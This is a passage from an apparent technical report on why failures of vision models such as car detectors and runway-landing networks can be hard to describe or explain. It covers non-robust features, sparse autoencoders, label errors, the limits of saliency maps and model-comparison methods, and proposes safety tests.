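Suppose the engineers test every description they can think of for Group B, and none picks out new images on which the detector does unusually badly. The misses may still have something in common, because the detector may rely on a pattern that people cannot see. They may also come from a mixture of small difficulties, or some of the labels may be wrong. The engineers can check for each of these explanations, but only some leave a chance of finding a description later.

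### Patterns that people do not perceive

Training rewards a network for right answers, whichever pattern in the image it uses to reach them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that some of these patterns are invisible to people and still predict the right label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

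E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

which means that it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if it stays useful after the least favourable change δ from a set Δ of tiny changes to the image:

E[min_{δ∈Δ} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for prediction, but a tiny change to the input can reverse what it predicts. A faint texture that predicts "car" only until such a change would be non-robust, while the outline of a car would be robust.

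To find out how much such features contribute, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that they looked practically unchanged to people but contained faint patterns pointing to a different class. They labelled each image with that other class, so the labels would look wrong to a person. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they altered and relabelled all images of a given class to match the same other class, so everything visible in the training images pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier was still right 43.7% of the time.

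Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on these non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Later work qualifies this. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), a reply to their study, argues that some non-robust features are linked to visible ones and are easier to interpret than they look, while others are accidents of the dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks on non-robust features with methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. In the worst of the four training methods they compared, these features kept only 31% of the performance that the original images gave on CIFAR-10, while robust features kept 79%. The researchers call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training.

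A detector trained on labels can still depend on such shortcuts, whether or not they count as real features. But the result is another reason why failures that cluster in the detector's own embedding may look scattered in another model's.

Medical images also contain useful non-robust features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five datasets. On tissue slides, a classifier trained only on non-robust features had an accuracy of 59%, averaged over the classes, compared with 11% for guessing. Training classifiers to rely mainly on robust features lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue images from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on tissue images with added defects such as blur and noise. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels and the defects were artificial, so the effect in a hospital could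 be larger or smaller.

These experiments show that models use invisible patterns, but they don't show that the patterns cause errors on ordinary images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in 50,000 unaltered photographs. An ordinary classifier got 11,927 of them wrong, and a classifier trained to resist tiny changes got 2,140 of those right. When the researchers removed the fine detail from these 2,140, the ordinary classifier recognised about 680 (31.8%).

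The fine detail may have misled the classifier. However, it had all 2,140 photographs wrong to begin with, so any change in its answers could only improve its score on them. The same filter also made it fail on 15% of the photographs that both classifiers had recognised, or about 4,900.

Engineers can turn this into a test for Group B by adding a control. They slightly blur the 600 frames in which the detector missed a car and 600 similar frames in which it only just found one. If the detector now finds 200 of the missed cars and loses 20 of the others, fine detail probably misled it. If it finds 200 but also loses 200, the blur has only changed decisions that were already close.

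A misclassified photograph may contain no separate pattern to point out. Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of misclassified photographs into photographs that two classifiers had both recognised, and the altered photographs received the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The detail seems to mislead the classifier only in combination with the rest of its original photograph.

### Artefacts and real regularities

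People may fail to see a pattern because it is a by-product of the recording, or because their eyes cannot detect it. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the usual division into signal and noise leaves out artefacts, which predict something but arise from the way a device or program handles the data. A lens flare shows where the light source is, but its shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the light. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to most people. Those contrasts are real, so we cannot dismiss a pattern as an artefact just because we cannot see it.

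Buckner suggests three ways to tell the difference. Researchers can trace a pattern to the design choice that produces it, as they did with the checkerboard patterns in early generated images. They can check whether quite different methods find the same pattern. They can also intervene on the pattern and see whether anything else changes. For example, if someone has a migraine aura on every ride through a certain forest, treating the aura doesn't change the forest.

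Comparing different networks is not enough to show whether a car detector relies on a real regularity, such as a faint texture of car paint, or on an artefact of one camera. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so several networks could all learn the same artefact. The engineers would have to vary the camera as well. The result affects how long their safety evidence remains valid. If the detector depends on an artefact, a new lens or a software update could create failures that no earlier test contained. A real regularity is more likely to hold in another city. In either case, the engineers would still lack a description that a person could apply by looking.

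### Many small factors

Failures can also be hard to describe even when people can see everything that contributes to them. Suppose ten circumstances, such as low sun, a wet road, dark paint and a dirty lens, each make a car slightly harder to find. Each is present in half of all frames, independently of the others, and multiplies the miss rate by 1.5. If the overall miss rate is 2%, as before, the rate is 0.2% in frames with none of the ten and 12.4% in frames with all of them.

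A description that requires m of these factors fits a share of 0.5^m of the frames. It has a recall of 0.6^m and a lift of 1.2^m. For 100,000 frames and 2,000 misses, this gives:

| Description | Frames that fit | Misses | Recall | Miss rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 50,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| Two factors | 25,000 | 720 | 36% | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| Three factors | 12,500 | 432 | 22% | 3.5% | 1.7 |
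| All ten factors | 98 | 12 | 0.6% | 12.4% | 6.2 |
| At least eight of the ten | 5,469 | 335 | 17% | 6.1% | 3.1 |

A search for pairs of attributes with at least 1.5 times the average error rate, the setting Gannamaneni and colleagues mostly used, would find nothing, because every pair has 1.44 times the average. A search for triples would return 120 equally good descriptions. A monitor based on any of them would discard 28 correct detections for each miss it prevented.

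The rule "at least eight of the ten factors" does better than any combination of three, and a person could apply it with a checklist. These failures are therefore opaque if a description can only join factors with "and", but less opaque if it can also count how many are present. To use such a rule, the engineers would first have to know all ten factors and record them for every frame. Even then, no description in terms of these factors could sharply separate the misses from the successes, because the detector finds about 88% of the cars even in the worst frames.

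There is some evidence that the components of such a mixture exist. Chen and colleagues, who interviewed engineers and analysed common errors, list hidden objects, small size and low resolution among the difficulties inherent in the task. Several of these can easily occur in one frame. Features inside a model can combine in a similar way. Buckner reports Gabriel Goh's proposal that some non-robust features are "ensembles" of many features that are useless individually but useful together. This evidence does not show how common such mixtures are among the failures of real detectors.

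The engineers can recognise a mixture by using half of the frames to fit a score that adds up the recorded factors, then testing the score on the other half. In the example, the 5% of frames with the highest scores would have a miss rate of about 6%, well above the rate for any triple, and no single factor would account for much of it.

### Concepts without a word

People sometimes have no word for what a group of images has in common, even though they could see it if someone showed them. The best-known evidence comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed new to human play. Four leading grandmasters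 tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions, although they had seen only examples of the concepts, without definitions. With four players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from practice. A chess position also contains far less information than a street scene, so the result may not carry over to images.

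Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for model concepts that people have no words for. A good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. In their demonstration, they taught a language model new words that control the length and variety of its answers. People already had those ideas, so the demonstration doesn't show that people can learn a model's concept through a new word.

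The engineers can test this on Group B. They call the unknown pattern "type B" and show volunteers 200 labelled frames, 100 from the group's neighbourhood in the embedding and 100 from elsewhere. The frames from elsewhere must also show parked cars on city streets by day, or the volunteers will learn to recognise city streets instead. The volunteers then sort 200 new frames, half of each kind. Someone who guesses will get about 100 right and has less than a 1 in 300 chance of getting 120 or more.

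If most volunteers pass and agree with one another, the engineers can add "type B" to the attribute vocabulary and measure its recall and lift on new frames, as they would for any other term. The certifier's staff must also be able to learn the term. Otherwise the certifier is in the same position as with the radiologists who sense an abnormality but can't say what they saw.

### What a decomposition leaves out

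Engineers might try to take their terms from the model itself instead of a human list. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each embedding x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x̂ = b + Σ_j z_j d_j

Here d_j is a direction, z_j is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping nearly all the z_j at zero. People then look at the images in which a direction is strong and try to name it. The sum never matches the embedding exactly, and researchers measure what is missing as a share of the total variation, where x̄ is the average embedding:

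unexplained share = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

If a failure depends on the missing part, no combination of named directions will describe it.

Recent measurements of the unexplained share differ widely. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.2% for images of aircraft. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports a best result of 19% for DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model.

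Part of the difference may come from the measure. In a vision model examined in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction accounted for 96.2% of all variation, so an autoencoder could score very well by reproducing that direction alone. The one tested left only 1.3% of the total unexplained, but that is about a third of the remaining 3.8%, and the paper reports 34% unexplained for what it calls "content" variance. Changing 50 neurons to remove the extreme values raised the unexplained share of the total to 41%. The 0.2% for aircraft could therefore understate the gap, if one direction dominates there too.

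A sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary may still leave part of the embedding unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in language models. A linear formula could predict about half of it from the embedding. In the middle layers, the part that neither the autoencoder nor the formula explained stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. Whether this holds for vision models is an open question.

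The explained part is not always reliable either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from known features. Each explained 71% of the variation, but the best recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. They mostly found the most active features, so they are poorly suited to finding a rare cause of failure. In the vision model with the dominant direction, researchers trained the same autoencoder three times from different random starting points. On average, only 29% of the directions from one run had a close match in another.

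Two signs suggest that the missing part matters for a group of failures. First, the autoencoder may reproduce those images less well than comparable images that the detector handled correctly. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models, where unfamiliar inputs need more concepts and often leave a larger error. Second, the engineers can replace each embedding with its reconstruction and run the rest of the detector. If it now finds many of the cars it had missed in Group B, the missing part probably contained the cause of those errors. They need to run the same test on correct detections, because the replacement will also cause new errors.

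### Wrong labels and ambiguous images

Some apparent failures are labelling errors. Suppose 300 of the 100,000 test frames contain no car, but labellers mistook a trailer or a large bin for one. The detector correctly draws no box in these frames, but the test counts 300 misses. The wrong labels are 0.3% of the total but produce 15% of all misses. If all 300 misses fall into Group C, they make up 60% of it. Their share of all misses grows as the detector improves, because it makes fewer real errors while the number of wrong labels stays the same.

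If the labelling mistakes were random, people who study these frames won't find a common visual cause. If labellers repeatedly made the same mistake, the frames may form a tight cluster that looks like a weakness of the detector. This probably happened with the cars half hidden behind buses and fences in *VISLIX*. Wrong labels in the training data are a different problem because they can cause the detector to make real errors, as they did in the chest X-ray experiments by Liu and colleagues.

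Other images have no single correct label. Labellers can reasonably disagree about whether a car's reflection in a shop window counts as a car, or where a car partly hidden by a hedge ends. A detector's output on these images may be a failure under one labelling rule and correct under another.

Checking the labels is simple but laborious. Several people relabel the failures, mixed with correct detections, without seeing the old label or the detector's output. If they mostly agree with the detector, the old label was probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, the image is ambiguous. The correct detections need the same scrutiny, because if the original labeller and the detector both overlooked a car, the test does not record the miss. It makes sense to do this before looking for other causes, since the other tests all assume the labels are correct.

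### Failures with no common cause

Some of the missed cars may have nothing in common except that the detector missed them. When a decision is close, small chance differences in training can determine the result, so a slightly different network would have missed other cars.

The photographs that Zhang and colleagues studied behave partly like this. When they cropped a 2% border from every photograph, 738 of the 2,140 no longer met the criterion that the ordinary classifier was wrong and the other one right, but 873 new ones did, so the total hardly changed. They also compared the sets they got with different network designs. The number of photographs in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, was usually below 0.15, compared with about 0.02 for two random sets of this size. The choice of network therefore largely determined which photographs met the criterion.

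Zhang and colleagues attribute the turnover to the delicate fit between fine detail and its position in the image, but it could also occur if many photographs lay close to the boundary between two answers for any reason. For deliberately altered images, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that exploit non-robust features from "bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

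The engineers can look for such failures by retraining the detector on the same data with different random starting weights. If the misses in Group C were pure chance, a new detector with the same 2% miss rate would miss about ten of the 500 cars again. If it misses 300, something about the frames or their labels must be responsible. Frames that fail repeatedly and have correct labels could each belong to a separate small failure region, and the engineers can collect similar frames to find out. Misses that move to other frames after retraining are just as dangerous, because the detector will still miss 2% of the cars it meets on the road.

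### How far a better describer can help

New words, trained people or stronger describing models could make an opaque region describable. How much they help depends on why the region is opaque.

| Reason | New words | Training people | Stronger describing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern that people don't perceive | Little | Little, unless an instrument makes it visible | May detect the pattern, but people still can't check it by eye |
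| Many small factors | Only if the factors tend to occur together | Little | Can record more factors for a checklist or score |
| Concept without a word | Yes | Yes | Can find examples and suggest names |
| Part missing from a decomposition | Not on their own | Little | Only with a better decomposition |
| Wrong or ambiguous labels | Clearer labelling rules | Yes, for labellers | Can flag doubtful labels |
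| No common cause | No | No | No |

The case for optimism is strongest for concepts that have no word. Some failed descriptions also support it. For example, the model used by Alblas and colleagues gave a useless label to images from one poor-quality video. A better model might have identified the video quality, and could probably describe some other clusters that seem opaque today.

Even with a stronger model, people must still be able to check the description. Suppose a future model names Group B and very accurately sorts new frames into "type B" and others, but no person can learn to do the same. The engineers then have a high-dimensional monitor with a short label, which may be useful but gives the certifier no rule to check.

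Failures without a common cause can never be described as a group, because they have no pattern to describe. A fluent description would be worse than none, since it would suggest that the danger is confined to certain conditions. Failures that arise from a mixture of small factors can be described only partly. A long checklist can identify frames with a higher risk, but the detector will still find most of the cars in those frames.

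Engineers who report a region as opaque should therefore say which of these causes they tested for and how they searched for a description. They should also name the detector version, because retraining can move the failures and make the old search obsolete.

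## Why explanations can miss what a model cannot do

Engineers can also study a single output, often with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to it. Such a map can look convincing even when the model lacks a capability it needs. For example, a detector that was never trained on electric scooters may label a scooter rider a pedestrian. The map would probably mark the rider's head, body and legs, which are reasonable evidence of a pedestrian. The car may then predict that the rider will move at walking speed, and an engineer would see nothing in the map to suggest that the detector had missed the scooter.

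The general argument goes as follows:

1. Most explanations point to features that the model used.
2. A capability limit is something the task requires that the model has not learned or cannot represent, so it is a feature the model lacks.
3. Most explanations therefore don't point to capability limits, and they can look sound exactly where the model is blind.

Both premises are too simple, but the conclusion still holds for many explanations.

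### Features that count by their absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, confirm that saliency maps can mark only what is in the image. They show that the maps therefore miss part of how models work, because a model can also use the absence of something as evidence. For example, a classifier may be more confident that a dog is an Irish setter if the image shows no snout typical of another breed. In their definition, a neuron (one of the network's internal values) encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's value.

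To find concepts that lower a neuron's value, Hesse and colleagues compute saliency maps for "Irish setter" on photographs of other dogs. The map shows a negative contribution where another breed's snout counts against "setter". They also search for the image patches that lower a neuron's value most. They tested these patches in one widely used classifier by pasting them into a corner of the 100 photographs on which each neuron responded most strongly. The average value fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with random patches and to 0.03 with the patches they had found.

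Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured patch appeared beside every benign lesion and no malignant one. They then used two corrections during training. The first discouraged the classifier from treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, and the second also discouraged it from treating a missing patch as evidence of a malignant one. The table shows the share of lesions each classifier got right.

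| Correction | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, patch | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Presence of the patch | 96% | 66% | 17% | 88% |
| Presence and absence | 91% | 74% | 43% | 88% |

On images without patches, the classifier with both corrections was right 81% of the time on average, the same as one trained without the bias. A coloured patch still cut the share of malignant lesions that the corrected classifier recognised, from 88% to 43%, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that their strategy removes the bias.

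An explanation can also point to features that are absent from the image, so the first premise needs correcting. However, a model can use the absence of a spaniel's snout only if it has learned to detect such snouts. These methods can't reveal a concept that the model never learned, such as the scooter.

### Saliency scores that say little about the model

Some saliency maps don't show which features the model used. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the maps from certain methods depend on neither the model nor the process that generated the data. They compare these methods to edge detection, which needs no trained model. Other maps can show which part of an image a model used without showing how the model used it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example in which the maps for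 "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. It applies to methods that give each feature of an input, such as a pixel, a score for its contribution to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input x with a baseline, which may be a black image or the training data. Both have two properties:

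- **Completeness.** The scores φ_j add up to the difference between the model's output f(x) and its average output on the baseline: Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up separate functions of the individual features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the output stays the same or rises when one feature changes slightly. Specificity is the chance that the engineer correctly concludes "stays the same", and sensitivity is the chance of correctly concluding "rises", each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any rule that uses only the scores,

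specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

An engineer who ignores the scores and flips a coin also reaches 1.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline includes values outside that range. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet both.

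A model with a single input pixel shows why the scores can fail. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the model's output is 0.8 at both values. By completeness, the score must be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. But the output could be flat around 0.5 or rise steeply there. The score is zero in both cases because it depends on the output at the baseline, which is far from the image being explained.

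This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead for every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the scores could predict if the output was sensitive to a feature and which way the feature would move it. On the three image datasets, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler methods were all close to random guessing. These tests used only single pixels, whereas engineers usually look at whole regions of a saliency map. The theorem does extend to groups of features.

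Despite this result, several methods still work in particular cases. Most scoring methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model. The gradient (the slope of the output at x) is reliable for a sufficiently small change to one feature. For larger changes, engineers can alter the feature many times and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many trials this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the engineer wants to know whether changing these pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 trials detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five trials, but the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

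### Misses where the features are present

Many missed objects don't fit the second premise, which equates a capability limit with a missing feature. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) distinguish five mechanisms by which detectors miss objects, each a failure of a specific component of the detector. The mechanisms behind the misses differed significantly between standard test datasets and images from robots, so engineers can't assume that a detector will miss objects in use for the same reasons it missed them on a benchmark.

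A detector can also respond to the right parts of an object and still not report it. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, includes an example of a missed motorcycle whose saliency map clearly marks the tank and the right throttle. The detector's confidence that this was a motorcycle was only 0.13, below the 0.5 required to report an object. A lower threshold would have let this detection through, along with more false alarms.

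To explain a missed object, engineers have to tell the explanation method where the object is. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes a method that takes the object's true bounding box and finds the parts of the image that would support a detection there. For a missed backpack, it marked the straps, so the detector had learned something about backpacks. If the map marks nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the necessary features. *BSED* (2023) also identifies regions that contribute negatively, which can show whether a detector found too little evidence for an object or whether one region of the image counted against it.

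These methods weaken the argument's conclusion, because an empty map can indicate a missing capability. The engineers could try this on Group B, the 600 misses that lie close together in the detector's embedding. If the maps marked wheels or windscreens in 350 of the frames, that would suggest that the detector had some of the right features but gave them too little weight. If they marked nothing relevant in the other 250, that would suggest that it lacked those features. The engineers would also need maps for similar cars that the detector found, to check whether the method returns empty maps for those too. They should then confirm the result by editing the images, given what Bilodeau and colleagues found about such scores.

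A monitor on the road can't use this approach because it has no information about where the missed car is. The approach also doesn't help with the scooter rider if every person in the test data is labeled a pedestrian, because the output then counts as correct and nobody asks for an explanation.

### Asking what would change the answer

Contrastive explanations deal with absence more directly, by stating both what in the image supports the answer and what would have changed the answer had it been there. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) compares this to medicine, where a diagnosis can depend on symptoms the patient doesn't have, such as sputum and chills. The method looks for the smallest set of additions that would move an image into another class. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) extends the idea to realistic photographs. It uses functions that each measure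 an attribute, and looks for a few attributes that, if added, would change the class while keeping the image realistic.

A search for contrastive explanations returns only additions that change the model's output. If a detector ignores scooters, adding one won't change its output, so the scooter will never appear in an explanation. To find a capability limit, engineers have to look for additions that should change the output but don't.

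Engineers can test for a missing capability with an experiment. Suppose a detector has a class for cyclists, and the engineers want it to treat scooter riders the same way because both move faster than pedestrians. They take 200 images of pedestrians and make two copies of each, adding a bicycle to one and a scooter to the other. The detector's output changes to "cyclist" for 180 of the bicycle images but only ten of the scooter images. The bicycle results show that the editing works, so the detector probably doesn't recognise scooters as vehicles.

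This test can reveal a missing capability that no saliency map would show, but only if someone thinks of scooters first. The attribute functions in the published method have the same weakness, so the approach is of little use for limits that people have no name for.

### Comparing a model with a stronger one

Comparing a model with a stronger one can reveal a capability it lacks, even if nobody named that capability in advance. In *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona trained a small network to distinguish handwritten threes, fives and eights. They saved one version after the first pass through the training data and another after the fifth. Accuracy was 94% for the first version and 98% for the second, so the first made three times as many errors. They then explained both versions with a standard method, which splits the embedding into a few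 concepts and shows the images in which each concept is strongest.

The explanations of the two versions of the model were effectively the same. The method shows the clearest examples of each digit, which both versions handled well, but the versions differed on images that the early version was less certain about. Two other standard methods also failed to show this difference. This is direct evidence for the argument's conclusion, although it comes from one very simple task.

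Their own method, RDX, compares the two embeddings directly. For every pair of images, it ranks how near the second image is to the first in each model. If the rank is a in model A and b in model B, it computes

G = tanh[γ · (a − b) / min(a, b)]

where γ is a constant and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A negative value means that the images are closer together in A. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. A change from rank 1 to rank 101 gives −100 before scaling, while a change from 500 to 600 gives only −0.2. RDX then groups images that are close together in A but not in B. For the digits, this picked out images that the early version treated as similar and the later version told apart.

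An earlier method by the same researchers, RSVC, looks for whole concepts that one model has and another lacks. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), by Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, describes these steps:

1. Cut a set of images into patches and pass them through both models.
2. Split each model's embeddings into a small number of concepts, and record how strongly each concept is present in each patch.
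3. Try to predict the first model's concepts from the second model's embeddings with a linear formula.
4. Compare the predictions with the true values. A low correlation suggests that the second model represents the concept poorly.
5. Put the predicted values back into the first model and see how much its answers change.

In the paper's illustration, both models represent the sky, but only one represents a blue jay's tail well. The last step matters because a model may lack a concept that makes no difference to the task. A low correlation also doesn't prove that the concept is missing, since the second model may represent it in a form that a linear formula can't recover.

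Engineers could use either method to compare a small detector that runs in a car with a large model that is too slow to use there. The comparison can only reveal limits that the large model doesn't share. The detectors that Chen and colleagues tested shared most of their worst slices, so another detector may be a poor choice for the comparison. The images also have to include the relevant cases. If none shows a scooter, the comparison can't reveal that only one model recognises scooters.

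### Gaps in the model's own domain

Engineers choose images from a written list of conditions called the operational design domain. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Ryan and McDermid, safety researchers at the University of York, argue that this domain is fundamentally different from the one in which the model actually works. People describe roads, weather and road users, whereas the model works with arrays of numbers. Engineers who base their tests too heavily on the human description will therefore miss hazards and become too confident.

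Ryan and McDermid give the example of a detector that reported a bus where an artist had painted a picture on a building. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which the automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about her path each time. They think that adding detail to the written domain, or testing more unusual cases, will close a few of the gaps but leave the basic mismatch in place.

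They propose that engineers first use the written domain to design the model, then examine the model to find out where it actually works. Engineers would account for any differences in the safety analysis. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous enough and they had no better way to deal with it, because retraining can move the gaps and force them to repeat the analysis. They would also base monitors on the model's actual limits instead of assuming that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, are equally hard for the model. Dario and colleagues' runway detector supports this last point, since it handled most foggy images correctly although its written domain excludes fog.

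Ryan and McDermid report no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible their proposal is. They expect translating the model's internal view into terms useful for safety analysis to be a substantial challenge. This translation is the main difficulty for opaque failure regions. Engineers could find such a region by interrogating the model and still have nothing to write in the refined description.

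Some engineers also can't inspect the models they use. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries. Four said they could treat their models only as black boxes, without access to the internal values. One explained that a supplier refused to reveal the details. Engineers in this position can still edit images and observe the output, but they can't compare embeddings.

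A later survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, separates gaps by their origin. Some parts of the operational design domain lie outside what the model covers because the training data were insufficient or wrong. Other gaps lie inside the model's own domain, and result from its structure or from the way engineers trained it. The survey gives the example of a traffic sign detector for Europe:

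| Sign | Where it lies | Why the detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign | Outside the written domain | The engineers never intended the detector to read it |
| A rare European sign | Inside the written domain but outside the model's | Too few training images show it |
| Another European sign | Inside both | The engineers chose training settings for the best overall score, and the resulting model didn't learn this sign |

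The last case can easily go unnoticed. Suppose the sign makes up 0.2% of the test images. With one group of settings, the detector is right on 97.5% of all images but never on this sign. With another, it is right on 97.3% and nearly always on this sign. Engineers who look only at the overall score will choose the first group of settings.

A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs may not help here, because the sign appears in the training data. If the detector mistakes it for a similar sign, a saliency map may mark the border and the symbol, just as it would for a correct answer. Separate scores for each sign would reveal the problem, but only because the engineers have already named and labeled every sign. The survey gives no estimate of how common such gaps are.

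### Checking a landing system for missing features

Valentin and colleagues carried out something close to the interrogation that Ryan and McDermid propose. They wanted evidence that their network, which locates runway corners, relies on the runway rather than on incidental features of the images.

They first used a method called K-SVD to build a dictionary of 512 directions, which they call atoms, and rewrote each patch's embedding as a mixture of at most eight atoms. The mixtures accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the embeddings they checked. As with sparse autoencoders, the unexplained remainder could still contain the cause of some errors.

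They then divided the atoms into content and style. Their images come from a flight simulator and three sources of satellite or aerial imagery, which all show landing approaches but look different. An atom that is active about equally often in all four sources probably represents something they share, such as the runway. For each atom, the researchers calculated

CV = standard deviation of the four activity rates / their average

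For example, an atom active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of the patches has a CV of 0.14, and one active in 0%, 0%, 1% and 19% has a CV of 1.62. The half of the atoms with lower CVs counts as content and the other half as style. In a slightly curated selection, the content atoms responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon, while the style atoms responded to textures and rendering artefacts.

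Valentin and colleagues measured how much the network relies on each atom by multiplying the atom's average strength by the weight that the final stage gives to its direction. Content atoms accounted for 81.7% of the total, which is consistent with the network mainly using the runway. But the researchers acknowledge that if all four sources happen to show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies will also count as content.

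The reliance score is also a weak indicator of how well the network works. The first version started from DINOv2, the general-purpose vision model, and the researchers trained a second version from random weights.

| | Started from DINOv2 | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on content atoms | 82% | 80% |
| Average error on test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Median error on test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |

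The second version's average error was about 70% larger, but the reliance scores were statistically indistinguishable. Valentin and colleagues note that the score can't explain the difference in error. As with the handwritten digits, descriptions of which features the models used looked almost the same for the better model and the worse one.

Their other contribution is a check for missing features. It combines the patch embeddings into a single summary of the image, giving most weight to the patches that the network used for its answer. It then records which atoms are present in the summary and calculates

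p = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j), with b ≤ 0 and β_j ≥ 0

where a_j is 1 if atom j is present and 0 if not, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Because b can't be positive and the weights β_j can't be negative, the check starts from distrust, and each atom it finds can only increase its trust. Suppose b is −3, an atom for threshold markings has a weight of 2 and one for runway edges has a weight of 1.5. If both are present, p is 0.62. If only the edges are present, p falls to 0.18, and an engineer can see that the threshold markings are missing.

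During training, a penalty on the weights reduced most of them to zero. In one version, 34 of the 512 atoms remained, and 78% of these were content atoms. This version scored 0.96 at separating acceptable from unacceptable images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The test was easy, however. The acceptable images showed the whole runway, and the researchers made the unacceptable ones by cropping the same pictures so that all four corners lay outside the frame. A landing system should reject such images, but certifiers worry about subtler failures. The network's median error on ordinary images was 1.9 pixels, so about half of them had errors above 1.9 pixels, and position estimates can go badly wrong at two pixels. These images all showed the whole runway, so the check learned to accept them.

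Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" to refer to absent features, while Guérin and colleagues use it to refer to wrong outputs. A monitor's high score at detecting absent features therefore doesn't show that it will catch wrong outputs.

The check also can't find a feature that the network never learned, because the dictionary comes from the network's own embeddings. Suppose some runways have an unusual marking that changes the correct corner positions, and the network has learned nothing about it. No atom represents the marking, so the check will find the familiar edges and threshold markings and accept the wrong answer. Valentin and colleagues plan to specify which atoms a landing network should have and to measure how completely the dictionary covers them. The specification could reveal an unlearned feature if the people who write it know that the task requires that feature.

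A harder test would use only images that show the whole runway. The engineers would see whether the check gives lower scores to images where the network's error is above two pixels than to the rest. If it doesn't, the check is still a way to reject images without a runway that people can understand, but the certifier shouldn't count it as protection against misplaced corners.

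## How much explainable monitors catch

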